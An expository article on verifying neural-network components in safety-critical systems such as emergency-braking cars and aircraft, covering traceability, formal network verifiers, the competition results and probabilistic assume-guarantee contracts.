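# Verifying Learned Components in Cyber-Physical Systems and Linking the Evidence into a Chain of Trust

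## Why learned components are hard to verify

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, software senses and acts on the physical world. Errors in the software can kill people, so engineers specify what it must do and check the code against that specification. Many of these systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component is usually a neural network, which is a very large numerical function. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. People don't write the weights by hand and can't read a requirement off them. In *Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI-based Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2023 specialists' meeting, Hasuo, Johnsen and Leucker judged that rigorous model-based verification still applied mainly to non-learning systems in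 well-understood environments.

### A car with automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. This description comes from the US Department of Transportation's 2024 rule requiring the systems on light vehicles. Carmakers had already promised to fit them voluntarily, and the last of them has now met that commitment for nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

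*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for verifying such systems part by part, uses a simplified braking car as its example. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with three sensors. The radar's maker guarantees a bounded error if the vehicle ahead has at least a certain width. The laser's maker guarantees the same if the air is free of rain, snow and the like. The third sensor is a learned camera system, which the carmaker expects to work well but which has no guarantee. The perception system takes the median of the three readings, a controller turns that distance into a throttle signal, and an actuator accelerates or brakes the car accordingly.

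Taking the median of the radar, laser and camera readings protects the car against one bad reading. If the radar and laser are both within half a metre of the truth, the median is too, even if the camera is wrong. In rain or behind a motorcycle, one of those two sensors is no longer guaranteed to be that accurate, and the median then depends on readings with no guaranteed accuracy.

A regulator's top requirement might be that the car stays at least *x* metres behind the car ahead in at least *y* per cent of driving situations, with confidence *z*. The percentage is meaningful only once someone has specified how often each kind of situation occurs. Confidence *z* means that the test procedure must be strict enough that a car falling short of *y* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *z*. If *y* is 99 per cent and *z* is 95 per cent, 299 independently drawn situations without a failure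 are enough, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

The US rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to stop without striking the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, which carmakers called unrealistic when they asked a court to overturn the rule (Shepardson, 2025, *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*). In November 2026 the regulator proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031, saying that the technology had progressed less than expected (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

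### Terms

Verification means showing that a system or one of its parts meets its specification. The controller's specification might require it to order full braking whenever the distance falls below a danger threshold that depends on the current speed. An engineer can check the code against this requirement without driving the car.

Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. The car may keep its *x* metres in every test and still be dangerous on wet roads if whoever chose *x* was thinking of dry ones.

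The controller, machine and environment form a closed loop, in which each affects the next input of the others. When a car brakes, the gap to the vehicle ahead changes, and so does the next camera image. One wrong reading may do no harm if the following ones are right, but a run of small errors in the same direction can end in a collision. Testing the camera system on separate photographs does not show whether its errors will lead to a collision.

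The operational design domain is the list of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For the braking car, these might be paved roads, speeds up to 130 km/h, and rain but not snow. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), a paper about aircraft, says the list should include the expected proportion of each condition. These proportions would give the *y* per cent its meaning.

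A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when that assumption holds. The radar's contract states that the error stays within the bound if the vehicle ahead is wide enough. The actuator's contract states that an order to brake fully must reduce the speed by a stated amount. Formal rules exist for combining such contracts into a claim about the whole car.

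An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The braking car's case would have the requirement with *x*, *y* and *z* at the top and, below it, claims about the sensors, controller and brakes, each supported by a proof, test log or supplier's guarantee. The international rules for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 take this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

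### How engineers trace requirements into code

Aviation has the strictest version of the conventional method. Under its software standard, DO-178C, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the test cases that check that code, and the test results. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, they refine system requirements into high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, then source code, and link each layer to its neighbours in both directions (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Tracing forward reveals requirements that nobody has implemented, and tracing backward reveals code that serves no requirement. Certifiers call this extraneous code and treat it as a fault even when it works correctly.

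The braking car's controller suits this method well. Vin and colleagues print part of its code, including two lines that keep the throttle signal from rising above zero when the car is at or above its maximum speed. An engineer can link those lines back to a requirement ("do not accelerate at or above maximum speed") and forward to a test that feeds in an excessive speed and checks the throttle signal. A reviewer can then follow the links to see why the lines are there, without asking the programmer.

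### Where a neural network breaks the trace

The same exercise fails for the camera system. The program that runs the network is short and easy to trace, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and what it computes depends on the weights. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) mentions networks with up to 60 million weights in its own versions of a braking example. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why no one can link the weights to requirements. Different subsets of the weights affect the output for different inputs, so an engineer cannot isolate the effect of one weight. The values of the weights come from examples, whereas the constants in a conventional yaw controller, for example, come from physics or from a requirement. And the network's intermediate layers build representations of the image that people cannot interpret.

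Zietsman attributes much of the difficulty to randomness, since the aviation scheme assumes that the same input always gives the same output. For a camera network, randomness seems to be the wrong concern. Durand and colleagues consider only models that are deterministic in this sense, and traceability still fails, because a model can behave repeatably without any stated reason for what it does.

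An engineer could set aside individual weights and check only whether the whole network meets its specification. For "recognise a vehicle", that specification would have to define which arrangements of pixels contain a vehicle. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, and no known formula identifies the ones that show a vehicle. Seshia and colleagues think it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to formally define each type of road user. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to define "pedestrian" in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French aerospace, rail and car industries. The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them but is defined only as "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches anything that software could test in an image.

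A distance is easier to specify because the reading must lie within a given error of the true distance. But the image does not contain the true distance, so somebody has to supply it for each case from another instrument or a simulator. Somebody still has to decide whether a trailer, or a car pictured on a billboard, counts as the car ahead.

In practice, the training data supply what the written requirements leave out. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must count as part of the specification. It must therefore meet the usual demands on a specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency, and must also represent the real environment. If the training images include few lorries at dusk, the specification is incomplete for that case, and a reviewer will not discover this by reading the requirements document. Such omissions matter because failing to recognise a vehicle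 can be fatal, as in an accident Hasuo and colleagues recall, in which a self-driving car's sensor system failed to identify a large truck and trailer crossing the highway. Developers cannot simply certify that the dataset is representative because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

Durand and colleagues accept this consequence and trace the data instead, keeping every image and label under version control. A reviewer can then see which images went into which model, but not why the car braked, because they cannot trace a particular decision to an image the way they can trace a line of code to a requirement.

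Retraining makes verification even harder. A programmer who corrects the speed limiter changes two lines and repeats the tests linked to them, but retraining the camera network on a thousand new images of dusk may shift every weight at once, and the network may improve at dusk and get worse at noon. Vin and colleagues warn that even small changes of this kind can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system that engineers have tested only as a whole. Such changes are also routine. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a recurring mismatch between the iterative development of learned components and aviation standards that require finished documents at the end of each phase.

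Durand and colleagues think a network can be certified despite the broken trace. They propose to treat it as a black box and certify it much as engineers qualify hardware, by measuring its performance across the operational design domain on test data that the developers have never seen. Whether this is practical depends on how rare failures must be. In their illustrative hazard table, a learned runway detector is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches, and demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure by the simple count used above. Functions whose failure would be catastrophic are allowed to fail only once in a billion approaches, which takes about three billion trials. Durand and colleagues use more efficient sampling to reduce the number of trials, and they put conventional monitors around the detector so that it never controls the aircraft directly.

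### Verified AI as a research aim

Seshia and colleagues named the more ambitious goal "verified AI", meaning AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements. They start from formal verification as chip designers practise it. A verifier takes a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and a property, Φ, and determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment, usually giving a counterexample if it does not.

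For a braking car with a learned camera system, all three inputs are hard to specify. *S* contains millions of weights, Φ depends on a definition of road users that is difficult to give, and *E* has to cover weather, sensors and other drivers. An engineer can make *E* safe by allowing every conceivable behaviour, but the verifier then reports so many impossible crashes that its output is useless. Probabilities would help, but nobody knows them exactly. Seshia and colleagues add the challenges of building computing methods that can handle problems of this size and designing learned components that are correct from the start. Even if engineers meet every challenge, they think some situations will probably remain without a proof, so the system will need protection while it runs.

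### When the learned part is a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model does far more than the camera system in the example, which has one job and one output. It combines perception, reasoning and action generation in a single framework (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). In a car, such a model typically joins an image encoder to a language model and produces a planned path and a written trace of its reasoning, according to *AutoE2E* (2026).

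Perception and control are then no longer separate. There is no distance reading whose error could be guaranteed to stay within a bound, no median to take, and no separate controller with lines to trace. The language model also introduces new kinds of error. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists hallucinated objects and misread traffic situations, which can lead to phantom braking or missed pedestrians. Zietsman's point about randomness also applies, because language models commonly sample their outputs, so repeating a test may give a different result.

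People can read a driving model's written reasoning, which could help with verification, but that reasoning may not determine the path the model plans. *DriveMA* (2026) addresses a small part of this problem. Its model outputs a short driving decision, a "meta-action", and training rewards the model when its path agrees with that decision, which software can check. The approach set a new record on one driving benchmark, so adding a checkable step need not reduce performance. But the check covers only agreement between the decision and the path, so a decision to hold speed would pass even if the car held that speed into a stopped lorry.

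*AutoE2E* drops both the language and the sampling, which restores repeatability, but a single learned route still runs from the cameras to the path. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose splitting that route. Because safety requirements concern objects and distances, not pixels, they want the large model to produce an explicit description of the scene, with uncertainties and an "unknown" where it has no reliable answer, and they leave the decisions to parts that engineers can check. This is a research agenda, not a tested design, and the step from image to description is still learned, so its errors carry through to everything after it.

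### Three practical questions

If engineers can verify each module separately, a retrained camera system requires new evidence about the camera system and perhaps little else, and the radar maker's guarantee has some value as evidence. Vin and colleagues built their tool in the hope that verification can be split this way. But splitting it requires a specification for each part, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete one for perception.

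In aviation, evidence has to withstand review by someone other than the person who produced it, and Zietsman stresses that evidence is not sufficient just because it exists. A regulator reviewing the camera system was not present when the developers chose the images or stopped the training. The reviewer can inspect the relevant line of code in the speed limiter, but the camera system has no equivalent line.

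Conventional design phases produce requirements, designs, code and test results. Training also produces labelled data, the network's architecture, its initial and final weights, random seeds and logs, and developers could keep all of it. Durand and colleagues argue that certification needs only the finished model and test data kept separate from its developers. If Delseny and colleagues are right that the training data belong to the specification, submitting only the model and test data omits part of that specification.

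## The view that the network itself should be proved safe

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove things about it without interpreting its parts. Researchers in neural network verification therefore try to prove that a network meets its requirement, whereas Durand and colleagues would measure how often it fails.

The argument for proving the network itself safe is that a proof covers every input in a set, including those nobody thought of, while a test checks only one. The 299 failure-free situations in the earlier calculation support a claim about 99 per cent of situations, and only for the scenario distribution from which the testers drew. A proof over a range of distances and speeds needs no distribution, because it holds equally for rare and common points in the range. This matters for neural networks because their errors can lie very close to inputs that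 they handle correctly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) explains that a small change to an image, sometimes too small for a person to see, can make a network give the wrong answer. Random tests will rarely hit such a point, but a verifier that runs to completion either finds one or shows that none exists.

### The problem and the main methods

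A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*. The claim is that *f*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* whose output falls outside *Y*. If none exists, the claim holds.

A tiny network is enough to show the difficulty. Its inputs are x₁, between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂, between 0.1 and 0.3, and it computes:

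h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.6)

y = h₁ + h₂

Many networks apply ReLU at each neuron, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.7. The network meets it because the true maximum of y is 0.6, but a verifier has to establish that without trying every input.

Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, carries a range forward through each layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so h₁ does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.6 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. Adding the upper ends gives y at most 0.8, which does not prove the claim. This bound is too high because the method computes the two ranges separately, even though both neurons depend on x₂. The two maximums cannot occur together, since h₁ reaches 0.5 only when x₂ is 0.1 and h₂ reaches 0.3 only when x₂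 is 0.3.

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that dependence by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. For z between −0.1 and 0.3, the line 0.75(z + 0.1) is never below ReLU(z), so it is an upper bound on h₂. The other neuron, h₁, equals x₁ − x₂ because that difference is always positive. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.75x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.375. The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.65. This proves the claim at once, though it would not prove a stricter one, such as y ≤ 0.62.

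When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each piece separately, a method called branch and bound. With plain ranges, cutting the range of x₂ at 0.2 is enough. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.2. In the upper half, the limits are 0.4 and 0.3. In both halves y is at most 0.7, so the claim holds. The verifier can also split on whether a neuron is active. If h₂ is zero, y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.5. If h₂ is active, the x₂ terms cancel and y equals 2x₁ − 0.6, which is at most 0.6. This split also proves the stricter claim.

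Constraint solvers work with the same two cases. They write the network as a list of equations and inequalities, add the opposite of the claim (here, y > 0.7) and look for a solution, which would be a counterexample. With h₂ active, y > 0.7 would need x₁ above 0.65, which the input range rules out. With h₂ at zero, x₁ − x₂ would have to exceed 0.7, but it never exceeds 0.5. Neither case has a solution, so the claim holds.

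Larger networks are hard to verify because they have so many cases. Each ReLU can be active or zero, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoided many of the choices between a ReLU's two cases by putting each one off for as long as possible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists its successor, Marabou, and α,β-CROWN among the best-performing verifiers. α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN's linear bounds. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, accounts for each split when computing them, and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

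A verifier can also compute the whole set of possible outputs, the reachable set, instead of checking one claim. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, describes the input set geometrically and passes it through the network layer by layer. In its exact mode, it splits the set in two wherever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. For the tiny network, the exact set of outputs runs from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas plain ranges give 0.1 to 0.8. Computing a reachable set takes more work than getting a yes or no, but an engineer can feed the set into the next part of the system.

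### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, known as ACAS Xu, which became the field's standard benchmark. The networks are used to choose turn advisories that help aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest output.

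Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a requirement is easy to state precisely because the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so there is no need to define "vehicle" in terms of pixels.

Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

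A quarter of the queries ended in a counterexample, an input for which the network gives advice that its specification forbids. Such advice does not necessarily lead to a collision. To find out whether it does, an engineer has to work out how the aircraft would move in the seconds afterwards.

### Following the network around the closed loop

For the braking car, closed-loop verification starts from a range of gaps and speeds. The verifier computes every command the network could give in those states, then applies the car's equations of motion to get the set of states the car could reach by the next control step. It repeats the process from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run from every starting state is safe.

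A learned car-following controller is the closest case to emergency braking among the 12 benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with five layers of 20 neurons. It reads the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed and two settings, and outputs an acceleration every tenth of a second. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind a slightly faster car, which then slows down with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start.

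All four competing tools proved that it does. The slowest took 3.2 seconds and the fastest took 0.12 seconds, which is quick enough that a car might repeat the calculation while driving.

The scenario is mild, however. A hard stop on a dry road is about four times as severe, and the car begins with at least 26 metres to spare. The equations include air drag but not the road surface, so the proof does not cover a wet road. The most important limitation is that the controller receives the exact distance as a number. The proof would apply to the braking car's controller only if the median of its three sensors were always right, or if the verifier added the sensors' error to the input set. Nobody has a bound on that error for the camera.

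Longer or more complicated runs are harder to verify because each computed set has to contain the true one and is usually somewhat larger, and the excess carries into the next step. Suppose a controller corrects half of any deviation from the desired gap at each step. A deviation of up to one metre either way shrinks to half a metre after one step and about a millimetre after ten. A verifier that keeps only ranges records that the deviation is between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, but not that the two always have opposite signs. It must therefore allow for a deviation of 1.5 metres after one step and almost 58 metres after ten, so it cannot show that the car is safe, even though it is.

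Better tools describe the sets in ways that preserve the link between state and command, or they split the starting set into small pieces. Both remedies have limits, as three of the competition's cases show:

- For a quadrotor drone, CROWN-Reach, the closed-loop relative of α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed 58 minutes. Another tool, CORA, took 33 seconds. A third, JuliaReach, succeeded only with a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction.
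- For a pole balancing on a cart, where the controller acts every fiftieth of a second, only CORA produced a proof, and it did so after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction.
- For a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, no tool produced a proof for the full starting set. CORA's computed sets grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable.

None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues kept the 2025 benchmarks because several remained unsolved, and the list of solved cases hardly changed in a year.

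The outcome also depends on what the verifier assumes about the rest of the loop. In one benchmark, a closed-loop relative of the collision-avoidance networks, a pilot responds to advice to climb or descend. The tools tested four initial rates of descent. The aircraft stays out of the danger zone at the two lowest rates if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, but only at the lowest rate if the pilot always makes the worst choice. In another benchmark, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command at fixed intervals. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as reacting continuously, and the same network failed under that assumption.

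### How far the tools reach

A single network is easier to verify outside a control loop than inside one, and progress on that problem has been faster. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight teams the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months by having an AI coding agent write it. Verifiers can be wrong, and in 2026 the leading tools gave conflicting answers on at least one query.

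The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the sets closest to vehicles and cameras, and on the largest network in the competition.

| Task of the network | What varies within the input set | Queries | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Positions and speeds | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | Position, heading and scenery in generated images | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
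| Estimating the distance to a car | Distance and scenery in generated images | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognising indoor objects | Position or angle of the camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Detecting objects | Pixel values | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognising traffic signs | Pixel values | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images, 138 million weights | Pixel values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In December 2025, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues complained in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that researchers mostly verify simple networks, and they put the competition's largest at a few million parameters. That figure is too low, since α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about a network with 138 million (last row of the table). But a network's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. Some of those queries let only a single pixel vary, while the traffic-sign networks, with fewer than two million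 weights each, yielded no proofs. The object detector is also much smaller than those in use. It is a cut-down version of the well-known YOLO network, and its images measure 52 by 52 pixels.

### Robustness to pixel changes does not mean that vehicles are detected

Most queries about camera networks concern local robustness. The engineer takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly, lets every pixel vary slightly, and asks for a proof that the classification stays the same. The objection is that this is the wrong property for the braking car, because a network that outputs "no vehicle" for every image is perfectly robust.

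Starting from correctly labelled photographs excludes that network, but it also limits the proof to images close to those photographs. If each of the 1.8 million values in the earlier example's 1000 by 600 pixel colour image can move up or down by at most one step, the proof covers 3 to the power of 1.8 million images. That is far more than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. A photograph of the same lorry a metre further away, or at dusk, differs by much more than one step in many pixels, so the proof doesn't cover it. An engineer could prove robustness around every image in the training data and still not know how the network handles a kind of lorry missing from that data.

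Even this limited property often fails. The best of the traffic-sign networks recognises 96 per cent of the German signs in its test data, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries about the three networks. The queries let each pixel value change by at most 1 to 15 units, depending on the query. Robustness proofs are therefore worth having, because misreading a sign after an invisible change is a real fault. But Zheng and colleagues argue that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around it. The braking car's requirement concerns a distance in metres, and a proof that the network's answer stays the same does not show that the distance is right.

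One reply is to define input sets by physical changes instead of letting pixels vary freely. The engineer describes a change, such as a camera movement, and computes which images it could produce. The indoor recognition benchmark does this with a detailed three-dimensional scan of each scene. Its 93 proofs cover only tiny movements, about a hundredth of a millimetre of shift or a four-thousandth of a degree of rotation. A camera on a moving car shakes by far more than that. To cover realistic movement, an engineer would have to combine an enormous number of such proofs or find bounds that stay tight over much larger sets.

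A more ambitious reply is to replace the camera with a second network, a generator trained to draw the images a camera would take. In one benchmark, the generator draws an image from the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The network under test then estimates the distance from that image. Together they form a single network with five inputs, and the claim is that the estimated distance stays close to the input distance. This is almost the guarantee that the braking car's camera lacks, because it is stated in metres and covers every distance and every scene setting in a small range. The tools proved the claim for eight of the 21 queries and refuted it for 12.

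Such a proof depends on how well the generator represents real scenes. If the training images contained few lorries at dusk, the generator may never produce one, and the proof will not cover that case. The generated images are also small, at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the network that estimates the distance was trained in the same process as the generator. Good agreement between the two does not show that a separately trained camera system would do as well on real photographs.

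The method does make it possible to verify a closed-loop system that includes a camera. In the taxiing benchmark, a generator turns the aircraft's position and heading into an image, and a controller turns the image into a steering command. The 59 proofs show that, in each small region of positions and headings, the command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. An engineer can then replace the two networks with the formulas and their margins and verify the aircraft's motion with conventional tools. The result still applies only to scenery that the generator can produce.

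Developers can also train a network so that it is easier to verify. In another ARCH-COMP benchmark, a robot must steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. The developers trained one controller in the usual way and another on whole sets of states at a time, so that its output varies less within each set. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. For small controllers like these, training for verification seems clearly worthwhile.

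Training an image network to be provably robust lowers its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes on which ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy. When each pixel may change by at most 2 steps out of 255, one provably robust network classifies 84 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier can prove that the answer stays correct under any such change for 66 per cent. At 8 steps, the figures fall to 57 and 35 per cent. Dolcetti and colleagues see this loss of ordinary accuracy as a limit on practical use. In a car's braking system, the loss would itself be a safety problem, because a provably robust camera network that recognises fewer vehicles may cause more collisions than the network it replaces.

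## The view that each module should have a contract

A closed-loop proof for the braking car needs a bound on the camera's error. Advocates of modular verification want the camera's contract to supply this bound. They verify each part of the car against its contract, show that one part's guarantees meet the next part's assumptions, and derive the property of the whole car from the contracts together. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a standard method for complex systems.

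For the braking car, the links in the chain are the contracts for the perception system, the controller and the actuator. If all three hold, arithmetic on speeds and distances shows that the gap never closes to zero.

The main attraction of contracts is that engineers can verify each part with a different method, such as a proof for the controller's code, track tests for the brakes and statistics for the camera. They don't have to model the camera network and the brakes in a single calculation. Contracts also let a carmaker divide the work among suppliers, knowing in advance that parts meeting their contracts will together meet the top-level requirement.

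### Satisfaction, refinement and composition

*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which presents a tool of the same name for calculating with contracts, defines these ideas with sets. A behaviour is a complete record of the values that the system's variables take, such as every distance, reading and command during one drive. A component *M* is the set of behaviours it allows. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* contains the behaviours that meet the assumption and *G* those that meet the guarantee.

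A component satisfies its contract if

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*

A component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything. For example, a radar whose contract assumes a wide vehicle ahead still satisfies that contract if it reports nonsense when following a motorcycle.

One contract (*A*, *G*) refines another, (*A*′, *G*′), if

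*A*′ ⊆ *A* and *G* ∩ *A*′ ⊆ *G*′

One contract refines another if it applies in at least the same conditions and guarantees at least as much in them. If the car needs a radar accurate to 50 centimetres behind vehicles at least 1.8 metres wide, a radar accurate to 10 centimetres behind anything over 1.5 metres wide is good enough. Refinement is also the last step of the argument, where the combined contract of the parts must refine the regulator's requirement.

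Composition gives the contract of two parts working together. Writing ¬*A* for the behaviours outside *A*, the combined guarantee is

(*G* ∪ ¬*A*) ∩ (*G*′ ∪ ¬*A*′)

which means that both parts satisfy their own contracts at once. The combined assumption is

(*A* ∩ *A*′) ∪ (*A* ∩ ¬*G*) ∪ (*A*′ ∩ ¬*G*′)

The first term requires the surroundings to meet both assumptions. The other two cover behaviours in which a part breaks its guarantee even though its assumption holds. Although a part that satisfies its contract never behaves this way, including these terms lets an engineer drop any assumption of one part that the other part's guarantee already ensures.

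Incer and colleagues illustrate this with two buffers in series. The first takes an input *i* and guarantees an output *o* ≤ *i*, assuming *i* ≤ 2. The second takes *o* and guarantees *o*′ ≤ *o*, assuming *o* ≤ 1. Because *o* is never larger than *i*, an input of at most 1 keeps *o* within the second buffer's limit. The combined contract is therefore "if *i* ≤ 1, then *o*′ ≤ *i*". It omits the internal signal *o* and restricts the input more than the first buffer's contract does.

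Circular assumptions can invalidate such an argument. Suppose one contract says the camera is accurate if the car drives smoothly, and another says the car drives smoothly if the camera is accurate. A car that lurches and has an inaccurate camera satisfies both contracts. Pacti returns an error when two components feed each other and both contracts make assumptions about their inputs. The braking car is also a closed loop, but the contracts for its perception system, controller and actuator make no assumptions about one another, so the problem does not arise.

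Pacti could calculate only with linear inequalities in 2023, and *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) reports the same limit. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so parts of a braking argument need another method of proof.

### Three kinds of evidence

Under these definitions, a component either satisfies its contract or does not, and no camera system will satisfy a useful contract for every possible image. Vin and colleagues, who first posted their tool ScenicProver in November 2025, therefore give each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds and a confidence in that bound. The probability is taken over a distribution of scenarios, which the engineer writes as a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. A simulated run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails.

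A contract counts as satisfied whenever its assumption is false, which can make a component look more reliable than it is. If a contract assumes snow and only one run in a hundred has snow, the contract holds in at least 99 per cent of runs even if the component always fails in snow. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know how often the assumption was true.

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence. The first is simulation. The tool draws *n* independent situations, simulates each one, counts the passes and converts the count into a lower bound with a standard formula, the Clopper-Pearson interval. The user fixes *n* or a time budget beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would spoil the confidence. If every run passes, the formula reduces to

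lower bound = (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

where *c* is the confidence. This is the calculation behind the 299 failure-free situations, solved for the pass rate instead of the number of tests. After 1,000 clean runs at 99.9 per cent confidence, it is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993.

The second kind is a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. A valid proof means the contract holds with probability 1 under any scenario distribution. ScenicProver can translate only simple code into Lean. The code can use arithmetic, minimums, maximums and rounding, but not loops. This is enough for a median filter or a braking override, but not for the camera network.

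The third kind is a declared assumption. The user enters a probability and a confidence, and the tool treats them as if a sound test had produced them. The assumptions in the braking argument include the radar and laser makers' guarantees, entered as certainties, and a figure of 99 per cent for the brakes. The tool prints the finished argument as a tree and labels each of these entries "Assumed". Correct calculation cannot show whether the assumptions are true on real roads.

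*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) left open whether there is a sound way to extend testing from single properties to contracts. Vin and colleagues offer a statistical answer for simulated systems. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### How the bounds combine

Refinement leaves the probability bound and the confidence unchanged. When two contracts with probability bounds *p*₁ and *p*₂ are composed, the combined bound is *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, and the confidences multiply. Three contracts with bounds of 0.99, each held with 99.9 per cent confidence, give a combined bound of 0.97 with a confidence of 0.999³, or about 99.7 per cent. Ten such contracts give a bound of only 0.90, with about 99 per cent confidence.

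The probability bound does not require the failures to be independent. If each of three parts fails in at most 1 per cent of situations, the worst case is that the failures never overlap, and then at least one part fails in 3 per cent of situations. Any overlap makes that total smaller. The probability that all three parts work is therefore at least 0.97, even if rain disables two sensors at once. Assuming independence would hardly improve the bound, since 0.99³ is 0.9703.

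The rule requires all the bounds to refer to the same scenario distribution, so a brake supplier's 99 per cent figure from a dry test track cannot be combined directly with a camera figure from mixed weather.

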